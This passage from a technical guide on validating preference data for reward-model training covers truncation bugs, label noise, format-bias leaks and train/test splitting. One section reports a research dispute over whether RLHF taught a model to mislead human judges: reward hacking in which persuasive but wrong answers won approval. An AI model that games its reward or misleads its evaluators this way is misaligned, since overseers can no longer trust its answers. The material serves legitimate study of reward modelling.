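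Truncation can even remove the end-of-text token, from which Hugging Face's standard class for reward models reads the score. Interconnects found that one Mistral-based reward model's tokenizer cut off the end of long texts without putting that token back, although it was set to do so.

A RewardBench user found that a model's accuracy depended on how many texts it processed at once (the batch size). When the developers tested that model, its accuracy rose from 43.1% at a batch size of one to 47.7% at five. They then turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left, and the results for five batch sizes lay within 1.4 points of each other. Because they made both changes together, their figures don't separate the effect of truncation from that of padding. They still expected errors of 1–3% in most accuracy figures.

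The validator should tokenize each pair exactly as training will, then repeat the checks for matching prompts, non-empty responses and different responses on the resulting tokens. It should also confirm that the end-of-text token is present.

### Nine records through the validator

The records below are invented. The validator stops at the first check a record fails, and the length limit is 512 tokens.

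| Record | Contents | Check failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Is 91 prime?" Chosen: "No, it is 7 × 13." Rejected: "Yes." Ratings 5 and 1 | None | Accept |
| 2 | No rejected response | 1 | Reject |
| 3 | Chosen side asks how to boil an egg, rejected side how to poach one | 2 | Reject |
| 4 | Rejected response consists of three spaces | 3 | Reject |
| 5 | Both sides end with the same user message, "Thanks!" | 4 | Repair: delete it from both |
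| 6 | Rejected side has the role "bot" where the chosen side has "assistant" | 5 | Repair: rename the role |
| 7 | Both responses are "Use a sieve.", one with a space at the end | 6 | Reject |
| 8 | Chosen response rated 2, rejected response rated 5 | 7 | Reject and send to a person |
| 9 | Prompt of 480 tokens, responses that share their first 32 | 8 | Reject |

The two responses in record 7 differ only by a trailing space, so the validator has to strip spaces before it compares them. Otherwise the pair would stay in the data and train the network to score responses differently because of a trailing space. In record 8, the ratings contradict the label, but swapping the responses would be a guess because the ratings may be what is wrong. The repair to record 5 is safe only if the annotator judged the responses without the user's thanks. Repaired records go back to the first check because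 they may have a second fault.

The log for this run should show nine records read, one accepted unchanged, two repaired and six rejected, with one rejection each under checks 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. On real data, these counts are more useful when broken down by data source and by side. For example, if nearly all the blank responses are on the rejected side, the fault is probably in the program that collected the rejected responses. The log should also record how many texts the software truncated and how many tokens they lost.

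Validation and test pairs need the same checks before any reward model scores them. If a developer removes test pairs after seeing a model's scores, those scores can influence which pairs the model is tested on.

### What the libraries check

Libraries differ in which of these faults they catch. The table compares the documentation or code of four tools. "None described" means the documentation mentions no check, though the code may have one.

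| Tool | Same prompt | Identical responses | Blank or short responses | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Accepts a shared prompt or two whole texts | None described | None described | Drops the pair if either text is over the limit (1,024 tokens by default) |
| TorchRL | Puts one prompt before both responses | Drops the pair | Drops the pair if either has under five words | Stores every text at one fixed length (550 tokens by default) |
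| torchtune | Asks for identical prompts, describes no check | None described | None described | None described |
| OpenPipe | Stores one prompt for both responses | None described | None described | None described |

TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, is the only one of the four with a documented check for identical responses. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.reward*, it compares the two strings before tokenization. It then stores every text at the same length, so longer texts must lose tokens to fit. The code shows no second comparison after this truncation, so it would miss record 9.

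Its five-word minimum would also discard some very clear preferences, such as a correct short answer paired with a wrong one. The comment in the code describes it as a minimum for the prompt, but the code applies it to the responses. It would throw out record 1, where the rejected answer is a single word, and both sample records in the guide from OpenPipe, a service for training models. One of those samples asks for the capital of Tasmania, with "Hobart" as the chosen response and "Paris" as the rejected one.

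TRL and EasyDeL, another training library, drop overlong pairs instead of truncating them. This prevents cases like record 9, but it can remove many long conversations from the training data, and a developer who doesn't count the dropped pairs may never notice.

OpenPipe's format rules out mismatched prompts because each record contains only one prompt. In formats that store two complete conversations, the prompts can differ. PyTorch's *Preference Datasets*, a guide to an early version of the fine-tuning library torchtune, says the prompts should be identical, then gives an example from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data about a user helping their grandmother with her phone. The rejected side ends after one reply, while the chosen side continues with more turns, starting with another message from the user. The two sides share only the user's first message, so the chosen "response"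 includes words that the user wrote.

Tools also differ on where a prompt ends. A function in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* extracts the user turn that both sides share and uses it as the prompt. A reply to qxakshat in *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes a different convention, where the first message is the prompt and all the others are the response. Under that rule, any history the two sides share after the first message becomes part of both responses. The full text is the same, so the loss doesn't change, but a check for blank responses could pass a record whose last answer is blank.

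Users must do most of the data conversion themselves. NVIDIA's library NeMo RL requires a specific format, and NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* tells users with other data to write a preprocessing script. Such scripts can introduce errors. TRL's guide includes a script for votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The script removes ties, then marks response A as chosen if A won and response B as chosen otherwise. If a developer copied it without the step that removes ties, every tie would become a win for B, and the resulting records would still be well formed. The script also keeps only the first message of each conversation and the first answer to it, although the user's vote may have depended on a later turn.

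If a developer's records have no ratings, the developer can generate some for check 7. Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* puts the two responses in random order, has a language model rate them, and stores the ratings with the original labels for comparison. Check 6 should come first because the shuffling code identifies the chosen response by comparing texts, so it labels both responses in an identical pair "chosen".

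### A dispute over missing context

A pair can pass all of these checks and still lack the information needed to judge it. Critics have raised this problem with one well-known experiment.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages from the QuALITY data set, which averaged 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The team trained one policy against a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 people judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes for each answer.

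After the language model was trained with the general reward model, people approved of its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The team presented this as an unintended result of "a standard RLHF pipeline".

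To build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first reran the experiment with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the reward model's score rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained policies settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The original team's model had already answered B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF.

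They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before the policy saw it. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified 86–88% of the cut stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story, so they could score an argument on how it sounded but couldn't check it against the text.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also prompted the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. In a third run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the added context.

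| Run | Policy | Story | Accuracy after RLHF | Score up, accuracy down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Llama 2 7B | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| Corrected setup | Llama 3.1 8B, new prompts | Complete for both | 72% | No |
| Context removed again | Llama 3.1 8B, new prompts | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Near chance | No |

The last two rows show that the full story made a large difference to accuracy. When the critics removed the context again in the third run, the reward hacking (a rising score with falling accuracy) didn't come back, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop it. This undercuts their claim that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing context. They didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately, because each run needed eight large GPUs for about three days.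 They reasonably argue that the original result is fragile in either case.

Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking narrowly. Their definition excludes a policy whose arguments become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, although Wen and colleagues reported something close to that. Only a new study with human judges could settle whether people would still be misled, and Chandna and colleagues didn't run one.

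The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the story simulates a realistic judge. They added that truncation is common in RL software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They hadn't prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the model to deceive anyone, and they still described the behaviour as unintended, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

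In response to the point about realistic judges, the critics pointed out that the people who made the human judgments hadn't seen the whole story either, but had help that the reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations. The critics also objected that the paper never mentions the missing story. An appendix lists the inputs of the reward model fitted to human judgments, and the story isn't among them. But the list also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out the setup from that list.

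The reward signal seems to be the main problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only for correct answers, accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts produces misleading answers, but weak evidence about RLHF in which the reward model has the text it needs. A validator could have flagged the missing text by logging how much of each prompt remained after truncation, which here was about a tenth on average, and by comparing the reward model's input with what the annotators saw.

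This criticism applies less to the paper's programming experiment, which used no reward model and rewarded a program for passing two simple tests. People's acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They didn't rerun the training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the rise.

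## Finding wrong labels and misleading cues

A preference pair that passes every format check can still mislead a reward model. The annotator may have marked the worse response as chosen, or the label may be right but easy to predict from a surface feature, such as length or bold type, so the model learns that feature instead of response quality.

### How often annotators disagree

Published agreement rates range from 44% to 93%, largely because the studies compare different things. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate among crowdworkers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 60–70%. But people who compared outputs from the paper's own trained policies agreed with each other 93% of the time and with GPT-4 91% of the time. Outputs from differently trained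 policies may be easier to tell apart.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a harder comparison, in which annotators could also call two responses equally good. On 209 pairs, trained in-house annotators agreed with GPT-4 64% of the time, and annotators hired from the general public did so 44% of the time. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would produce agreement 33% of the time. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which may have been wrong.

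The share of pairs on which annotators disagree also rises with the number of annotators, because any split counts as disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. If each of four annotators clicked the wrong button 5% of the time, they would split on 18.5% of pairs even if every pair had an obvious winner.

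An agreement rate alone doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator chooses the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 72.6% agreement implies that about 16% of labels are wrong. But agreement would also be about 72.6% if annotators made no mistakes, all agreed on 45% of pairs, and split evenly on the other 55%.

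### Disagreement that isn't error

To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Annotators wanted different amounts of detail in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. They differed over formatting in 20% and 32%, and the prompt was ambiguous in 20% and 22%. In one ambiguous prompt, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other acted like one and displayed a command prompt.

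Mistakes in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of disputes in the two collections. In those cases, an annotator could have missed the mistake or thought it unimportant. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be honest. However, the researchers had to use judgment to sort the disputes, and their agreement with each other was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58–0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

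Reward models trained in the usual way still score two responses far apart when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a regression model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and tested it on held-out pairs. The average gap between the two scores was 1.57 where annotators agreed and 1.22 where they diverged. Training on each annotator's judgment separately made the gaps smaller, but they still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from the rest. The team had more success with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, which can represent how much raters differ.

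### Finding suspect labels

The most direct way to check a label is to ask more people. If each annotator is wrong 16% of the time, independently, a majority of three is wrong 7% of the time and a majority of five 3%. A majority vote can't settle a pair on which opinion is divided, but the individual votes show the division. Because extra votes on every pair are expensive, developers look for cheaper ways to find the pairs most likely to be mislabeled.

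One way to find wrong labels is to use the reward model's own margins. Wang, Zheng and colleagues first described this approach in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, shuffling the pairs differently each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." and the rejected one gives a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair's average margin was −5.86, and its label is almost certainly wrong.

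To test the method more broadly, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, then sorted the pairs by average margin and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in the group with margins closest to zero, and only 16.4% in the group with the lowest. Large negative margins are therefore a fairly good sign of wrong labels, at least as judged by GPT-4. Margins near zero are mostly a sign that neither response is clearly better.

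Developers can also have a language model judge the pairs directly, with the responses in random order. How much to trust its verdicts depends on the model and the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that on JudgeBench's difficult pairs, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o scored 59.8% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest setting.

### Why a model can't check its own training labels

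A reward model tends to fit the labels it was trained on, including the wrong ones. Wrong labels on easy pairs contribute heavily to the loss, so training adjusts the model most strongly to fit the labels a developer would like to catch. After enough passes over the data, the margin on such a pair turns positive, and the pair no longer looks mislabeled.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' 25% figure has this problem because all ten models had trained on the pairs they scored. Shuffling the data doesn't help, since every model still trains on every label. The figure would probably have been higher on unseen pairs. Reward models in the same study ranked only about 70% of validation pairs as labelled, so their rankings contradicted about 30% of the labels. The comparison with GPT-4 is sounder because it used validation pairs.

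The remedy is to judge each pair with a model that didn't train on it. K-fold checking does this for a whole training set:

1. Divide the training pairs into k parts, or folds, typically five. Keep all pairs with the same prompt in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside and train a reward model on the other four. Start from the original language model each time, because weights left over from an earlier round have already seen the pairs.
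3. Score the fold that was set aside and record the margin of each pair.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn. Each pair now has one margin, from a model that never saw its label.
5. Rank the pairs within each fold, since five separately trained models may stretch their scores differently. The most negative margins come first.
6. Show the top of the list to people who can't see the original label, mixed with some randomly chosen pairs. The random pairs show how often reviewers overturn a label that nobody suspected.

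With five folds, this takes about four times as much computation as training one reward model. The final test pairs should stay out of the folds, because their labels would otherwise influence which training pairs are kept.

The review in step 6 is essential because many of the labels the held-out models contradict can be correct. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels and the models pick the truly better response 80% of the time. Their picks contradict 800 of the wrong labels but also 1,800 of the 9,000 correct ones, so only 31% of the contradicted labels are wrong. Flipping all 2,600 would leave 2,000 wrong labels, twice as many as before. Flipping is safer when the models' margins are large. If the models are right 97% of the time in those cases, 78% of the labels they contradict there are wrong.

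K-fold checking finds labels that don't fit the rest of the data. It misses mistakes that annotators make everywhere, such as favouring the longer answer, because the models trained on the other folds learn the same mistake.

### Curation at scale

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used people, language models and reward models to clean a collection of 40 million public preference pairs, beginning with about a million. Annotators verified a "gold" set, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set.

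The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to each gold pair, retrieving more when the model gave a lower probability, p, to the human choice. They retrieved up to eight for a gold pair with p at or below 0.5, four for one with p = 0.6, and one for one with p = 0.95. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated this process eight times.

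For the remaining millions of pairs, the team trained a separate "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs only. The team kept a pair's label if the gold model agreed with it and either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage also agreed. Neither reward model had trained on these pairs, unless the public collections contained copies. The gold pairs were no longer fit for a final test, because the team had used them to choose the best reward model, to decide which pairs to label next, and as examples in prompts.

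In a test on the first of the eight rounds, human filtering of new pairs raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1. Adding similar gold examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone.

The annotation method also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search and other tools. The 0.4-point gain may be noise, because each method was used on a different batch of pairs, and the batches differed by up to 0.6 points before any cleaning. But the 3.2-point gain suggests that many labels are wrong because annotators had no way to check the answers.

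### Cheap tests for label leaks

A label leak is a feature that reveals which response was chosen but is unrelated to its quality. To test whether a data set has one, a developer can fit three simple predictors on training pairs and measure the accuracy of each on held-out pairs.

The first predictor uses only length, and can be as simple as always picking the longer response. If that rule is right on 62% of pairs, a reward model's 68% accuracy is less impressive than it seems. The model might be right on 90% of the pairs where the longer response won and 32% of those where the shorter one did, which is about 68% overall. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups would reveal this.

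The second predictor uses only formatting, such as counts of bold words, list items, links and emojis. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counts these features in four collections. Suppose a share c of chosen responses and a share r of rejected ones contain bold text. A predictor that picks the response with bold text, and guesses at random when both or neither have it, is right on 50% + (c − r)/2 of pairs. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the paper's counts.

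| Collection | Judge | Average words, chosen / rejected | Accuracy from bold alone | Accuracy from lists alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| LMSYS-Arena | Users | 192 / 160 | 51.5% | 53.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 63.0% | 55.9% |

A feature that scores low here can still bias the reward model. Bold text predicts almost nothing in RLHFlow-Preference because only about 2% of the responses contain any. Yet a reward model trained on that collection scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of 200 otherwise identical pairs. For rare features, it is better to look only at pairs in which exactly one response has the feature, and then to test the finished reward model on texts that differ only in that feature.

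The third predictor is given both responses but not the prompt. To measure how much the prompt contributes, a developer can train a small reward model with the prompts left blank and compare its accuracy with that of a normal one. High accuracy without the prompt can be harmless, since garbled text or a false statement is a bad answer to almost any question. But if every chosen response in a safety collection is a refusal, the predictor will be nearly perfect, and a reward model trained on the collection may reward refusing harmless requests too. Style may also reveal which language model wrote each response, and a network can memorise which model's responses are usually chosen.

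Each of these cues can be a legitimate reason to prefer a response. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may be longer because it covers more. To test whether people value a cue such as a list, a developer can show annotators the same answer with and without it and ask which they prefer. The weight given to a cue should also depend on the request. For example, if the user asked for one sentence, the longer response should usually lose.

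### Reward models that ignore the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, showed that standard training can produce a reward model that makes little use of the prompt. They took a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and two of its training data sets, then replaced the prompt for each pair of responses with prompts drawn at random from the same data. The margins between the two responses' rewards stayed centred on their original values, even though the responses no longer matched the prompts.

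The loss allows a reward model to ignore the prompt. Nearly every pair of responses appears with only one prompt, so training can widen the margin between their scores by scoring the responses alone. The test used pairs the model had trained on, so memorised labels could have produced the same result, and the test doesn't show how strong the effect is on new pairs.

The team's remedy first splits each margin m(x), where x is the prompt, into a part that depends on the prompt and a part g that doesn't. They choose g so that σ(m(x) − g) averages one half over the prompts that could have led to these responses. For example, if two prompts are equally likely and the margins are 3 and −1, then g = 1, and the prompt moves the margin up or down by 2. If the margins are 3 and 1, then g = 2, and the prompt moves the margin by only 1.

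The method trains first on pairs with a small g and leaves the others for later. Mao and colleagues report that the resulting reward models beat strong baselines.

### A format bias from a few hundred pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also measured how little biased data is enough to bias a reward model. They started from UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different quality ratings and deleted every pair that contained the format in question. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on the mixture for one epoch and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

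| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

With 200 test pairs, these figures can vary by about 3.5 points by chance, so the first step for bold could be noise, but the rest of the pattern is far too large to be. The starting data contained at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% of it is at most about 500 pairs.

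So few pairs were enough partly because the two responses in each pair differed only in bold type, so training could lower the loss on that pair only by raising the score for bold type. The team had also removed all the pairs that might have counteracted this effect. In ordinary data, some bold responses lose, so the same number of biased pairs would probably do less damage.

Training language models with the biased reward models raised the share of answers with bold text and lists. The share rose further when the language models kept generating new answers for the reward models to score.

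### Dropping, relabelling, balancing or changing the loss

Dropping the affected pairs is the simplest remedy, but it can waste the most data. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data. They compared this with a reward model that has separate outputs for quality and format. Training fits the sum of the two outputs to the preferences, while a penalty keeps the quality output from rising or falling with the amount of formatting. The format output is meant to be ignored after training. The last column gives the unweighted average of the four RewardBench categories, excluding test pairs that formatting could decide.

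| Method | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5 |
| Deleting pairs with either format | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4 |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7 |

Both methods removed nearly all the bias, but deletion lowered the score by six points. Some of that drop may come from having less data, since the team didn't try deleting 57% of pairs at random for comparison. The two-output model also discards any format preference that users really hold.

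Balancing keeps all the pairs but changes their weights. If the longer response won in 62 of 100 pairs, giving the other 38 a weight of 1.63 means that length no longer predicts which response won. The weighted data carries about as much information as 94 equally weighted pairs, whereas dropping 24 of the 62 would leave 76. But if many of the 38 are labeled wrong, weighting gives those errors more influence too.

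Developers can also add pairs that contradict a cue, but this only addresses the cues they have thought of. OffsetBias retrained an existing reward model on data meant to counter several biases, but not a bias toward formatting. In tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, the retrained model's preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

For wrong labels, the main alternatives to dropping are flipping the label and softening it. Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with probability α:

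loss = −(1 − α) ln σ(m) − α ln σ(−m)

Label smoothing gives every pair a finite best margin, which is 2.94 for α = 0.05. Smoothing every pair equally does little to limit the effect of a wrong label when the model scores the other response much higher. At a margin of −4, smoothing with α = 0.05 lowers the gradient weight only from 0.982 to 0.932. Setting α to 1 for a pair flips its label.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore tried three methods that treat each pair according to its average margin. The first flipped the 10% of labels with the lowest average margins. The second replaced each label with σ of its average margin, which gives the study-tips pair a target of 0.003, almost a complete flip, and a pair with an average margin of zero a target of 0.5. The third, the adaptive margin, kept the labels but trained the reward model to give wider margins to pairs with larger average margins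 across the ten models. The researchers then trained policies with the resulting reward models. MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and the Arena-Hard figure is a win rate against ordinary RLHF.

| Reward model training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Average answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.82 | 50.0% | 338 |
| Flipped labels | 6.22 | 55.2% | 364 |
| Adaptive margin | 6.11 | 53.8% | 356 |
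| Soft labels from margins | 6.32 | 55.3% | 386 |

The gains are real but modest, and the answers also became 5–14% longer, while automated judges tend to favor longer answers. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the policy from flipped labels beat ordinary RLHF on 66 of 100 harmful prompts and lost on 10. On ordinary requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20. The benefit may therefore be limited to the safety half of this data, where the team suspects that many labels are wrong.

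Their reward models also show why noisy validation pairs can mislead. Ordinary training reached a higher peak score on the original validation labels than training with corrected labels did. That advantage disappeared on validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned, because part of the original score came from predicting the annotators' mistakes.

Flipping labels also helped Liu and colleagues. They reversed the labels on pairs from the 14 million they had discarded and added those pairs back, which raised their best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. However, those scores may be affected by contamination.

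Every form of filtering removes some pairs that were worth keeping. It removes hard pairs first, because their margins are small or negative even when the label is right, and the easy pairs that remain aren't the best training data on their own. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the highest margins, its validation loss rose as its training loss fell. Filtering test pairs raises a model's score without improving the model. The group's reward models scored roughly ten points higher on validation pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label than on the full set.

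A k-fold check can also mistake minority preferences for errors. If one annotator in ten likes short answers and the rest like long ones, the check will list that annotator's labels among the errors. The published version of HelpSteer2 already leaves out pairs with high disagreement, about 2,000 of 12,000. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority votes can under-represent some social groups, and argues that pooling judgments determines which valid readings of a request the reward model learns.

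Before deleting flagged pairs, a developer can break them down by annotator, topic and language to see whether they are concentrated in particular groups. If a pair has several votes, the developer can instead keep it and use the share of votes for the preferred response as its label. A three-to-one split becomes a target of 0.75, so the reward model still learns from the pair but isn't trained as if the vote were unanimous.

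## Splitting the data and catching pairs that leak

After cleaning the preference pairs, a developer has to divide them into training, validation and test sets. Shuffling the pairs and setting a tenth of them aside for testing fails when several pairs share a prompt, as they do whenever labelers rank more than two responses.

### Why a random split of pairs fails

Suppose a labeler ranks four responses to one prompt. The ranking gives six pairs, and a random 90/10 split puts each pair in the test set with probability 0.1. If one pair is in the test set, the probability that the other five are all kept out of training is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, so for nearly every test pair, the reward model has trained on the same prompt. In 98% of cases, it has also trained on both responses in other pairs.

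The training pairs often determine the answer to a held-out pair. If the training set contains A over B and B over C, the labeler's ranking implies A over C. A reward model can get this third pair right without learning anything about quality, because the margin between A and C is the sum of the margins between A and B and between B and C. Once training has made those two positive, the third is positive too.

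| Test pair | Training pairs that settle it | Chance that training contains them |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C or C–D | None | 0% |
| A–C | A–B and B–C | 81% |
| B–D | B–C and C–D | 81% |
| A–D | Any chain from A to D through B, C or both | 97% |

On average, the training pairs determine the answer to 43% of test pairs. A reward model that memorised its training pairs and guessed on everything else would score about 72% (43% plus half of the remaining 57%), but only 50% on new prompts. The 72% would not look suspicious, because InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about as often.

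Splitting the data by prompt instead of by pair fixes this, because all six pairs from a prompt then land in the same set. Test pairs from the same prompt still aren't independent. If 600 test pairs come from 100 rankings and the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error would be 1.9 points if the pairs were independent, but 4.6 points if the model always got all six pairs from a prompt right or all six wrong. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged results within each prompt and then across prompts, so that prompts with many pairs didn't dominate the score.

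A leak can also push a score down. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper. Kirin trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states, to predict which replies people preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One probe read a single reply and labelled it chosen or rejected. The first version split the replies at random, so for 74% of test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. The two replies in a pair share a conversation but have opposite labels, and the probe tended to give a test reply the label of the one it had trained on. It scored 21.75%, far below chance, and the first version presented this as a finding about how the model stores preferences. When both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the split, the probe scored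 54.9%.

This is a single-author preprint about small probes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to full reward models. But the check Kirin proposes works for any split. It counts the units that have material on both sides of the split, and the split passes only if that count is zero.

### What to keep together

The prompt is the smallest sensible unit for splitting most preference data. Splitting by larger units makes the test harder, and each unit tests a different aspect of how well the reward model generalizes.

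| Unit kept on one side | What the test score measures |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Accuracy on new prompts of a familiar kind |
| Conversation | Accuracy in new conversations, with no earlier turn seen in training |
| Annotator or user | Accuracy for people whose judgments or requests are new to the model |
| Source data set | Accuracy when prompts, responses and labelling rules all come from elsewhere |
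| Time | Accuracy on material that appeared after the training data |

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, give a simple formula for what goes wrong when a unit is on both sides. Their tasks use artificial numerical data, but the reasoning applies here:

target = learnable signal + offset of the entity + noise

The entity might be an annotator who dislikes long answers, or a customer whose prompts all ask for the same kind of product description. If the entity appears in training, a model can learn the entity's offset and score well on its test examples. A new entity's offset is unknown, so only the learnable signal helps.

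Conversational data needs to be split by conversation because the prompt for a fifth turn contains the first four turns. Two prompts from the same conversation can therefore be different texts that share a long opening. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 prompts per customer. Templates cause a similar problem. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), which tests defenses against instructions hidden in documents, groups examples by the family of hidden instruction and by the underlying document before splitting them. It also keeps one whole task, editing, out of training to test whether the results transfer.

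Separate sources can be hard to identify because public collections include some of the same data. The data that Lin and colleagues used includes both UltraFeedback and a reprocessed version of it, so training on one and testing on the other would not test a reward model on a new source. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses more distinct sources, three collections about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and tests reward models on preferences that differ from those in their training data.

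When developers can't inspect a model's training data, they can use release dates to pick benchmarks the model is less likely to have trained on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) chose its benchmarks this way. It left out RewardBench, published in March 2024, because the models it started from came out in January 2025 and could have trained on it. A later release date doesn't guarantee that the test questions are unseen, though, since a new data set can contain old questions.

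The right unit to split by depends on how the developer will use the reward model. If it will score answers for new customers, the test set should contain customers who are absent from the training data. Holding out two units at once leaves many pairs unused. Suppose every annotator judges a random sample of prompts, and the developer reserves 20% of annotators and 20% of prompts. Only 4% of pairs combine a reserved annotator with a reserved prompt, 64% are available for training, and the developer has to leave out the other 32%.

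### InstructGPT's test on new labelers

Ouyang and colleagues split their data by labeler, leaving one of five groups of labelers out of training at a time. The reward models' accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% on the group left out and 72.4 ± 0.4% on labelers in the training groups.

Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so the models were 22.4 points above chance for the labelers whose data they were trained on and 19.6 points above chance for new labelers. They kept almost nine tenths of their advantage over chance with the new labelers, so most of what they had learned was not specific to the people who labeled the training data.

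The 2.8-point gap could overestimate or underestimate the effect of personal taste. The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the 72.4% comes from comparisons that the models had trained on. If it does, some of the gap is ordinary overfitting. The gap could also be too small because all the labelers had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. People without that preparation might disagree with the reward model more often.

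*PEBS* (2026) tests a reward model on a much more varied group. The model was trained on data from 1,113 participants in PRISM, a collection of conversations and preferences from people in 75 countries, and predicted the choices of 278 other participants with 64.0% accuracy. The lower accuracy doesn't show that varied users are harder to predict, because the prompts and models differ too. Measuring how much accuracy drops for new users would also require testing the model on unseen pairs from the original 1,113.

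### A leak check in six steps

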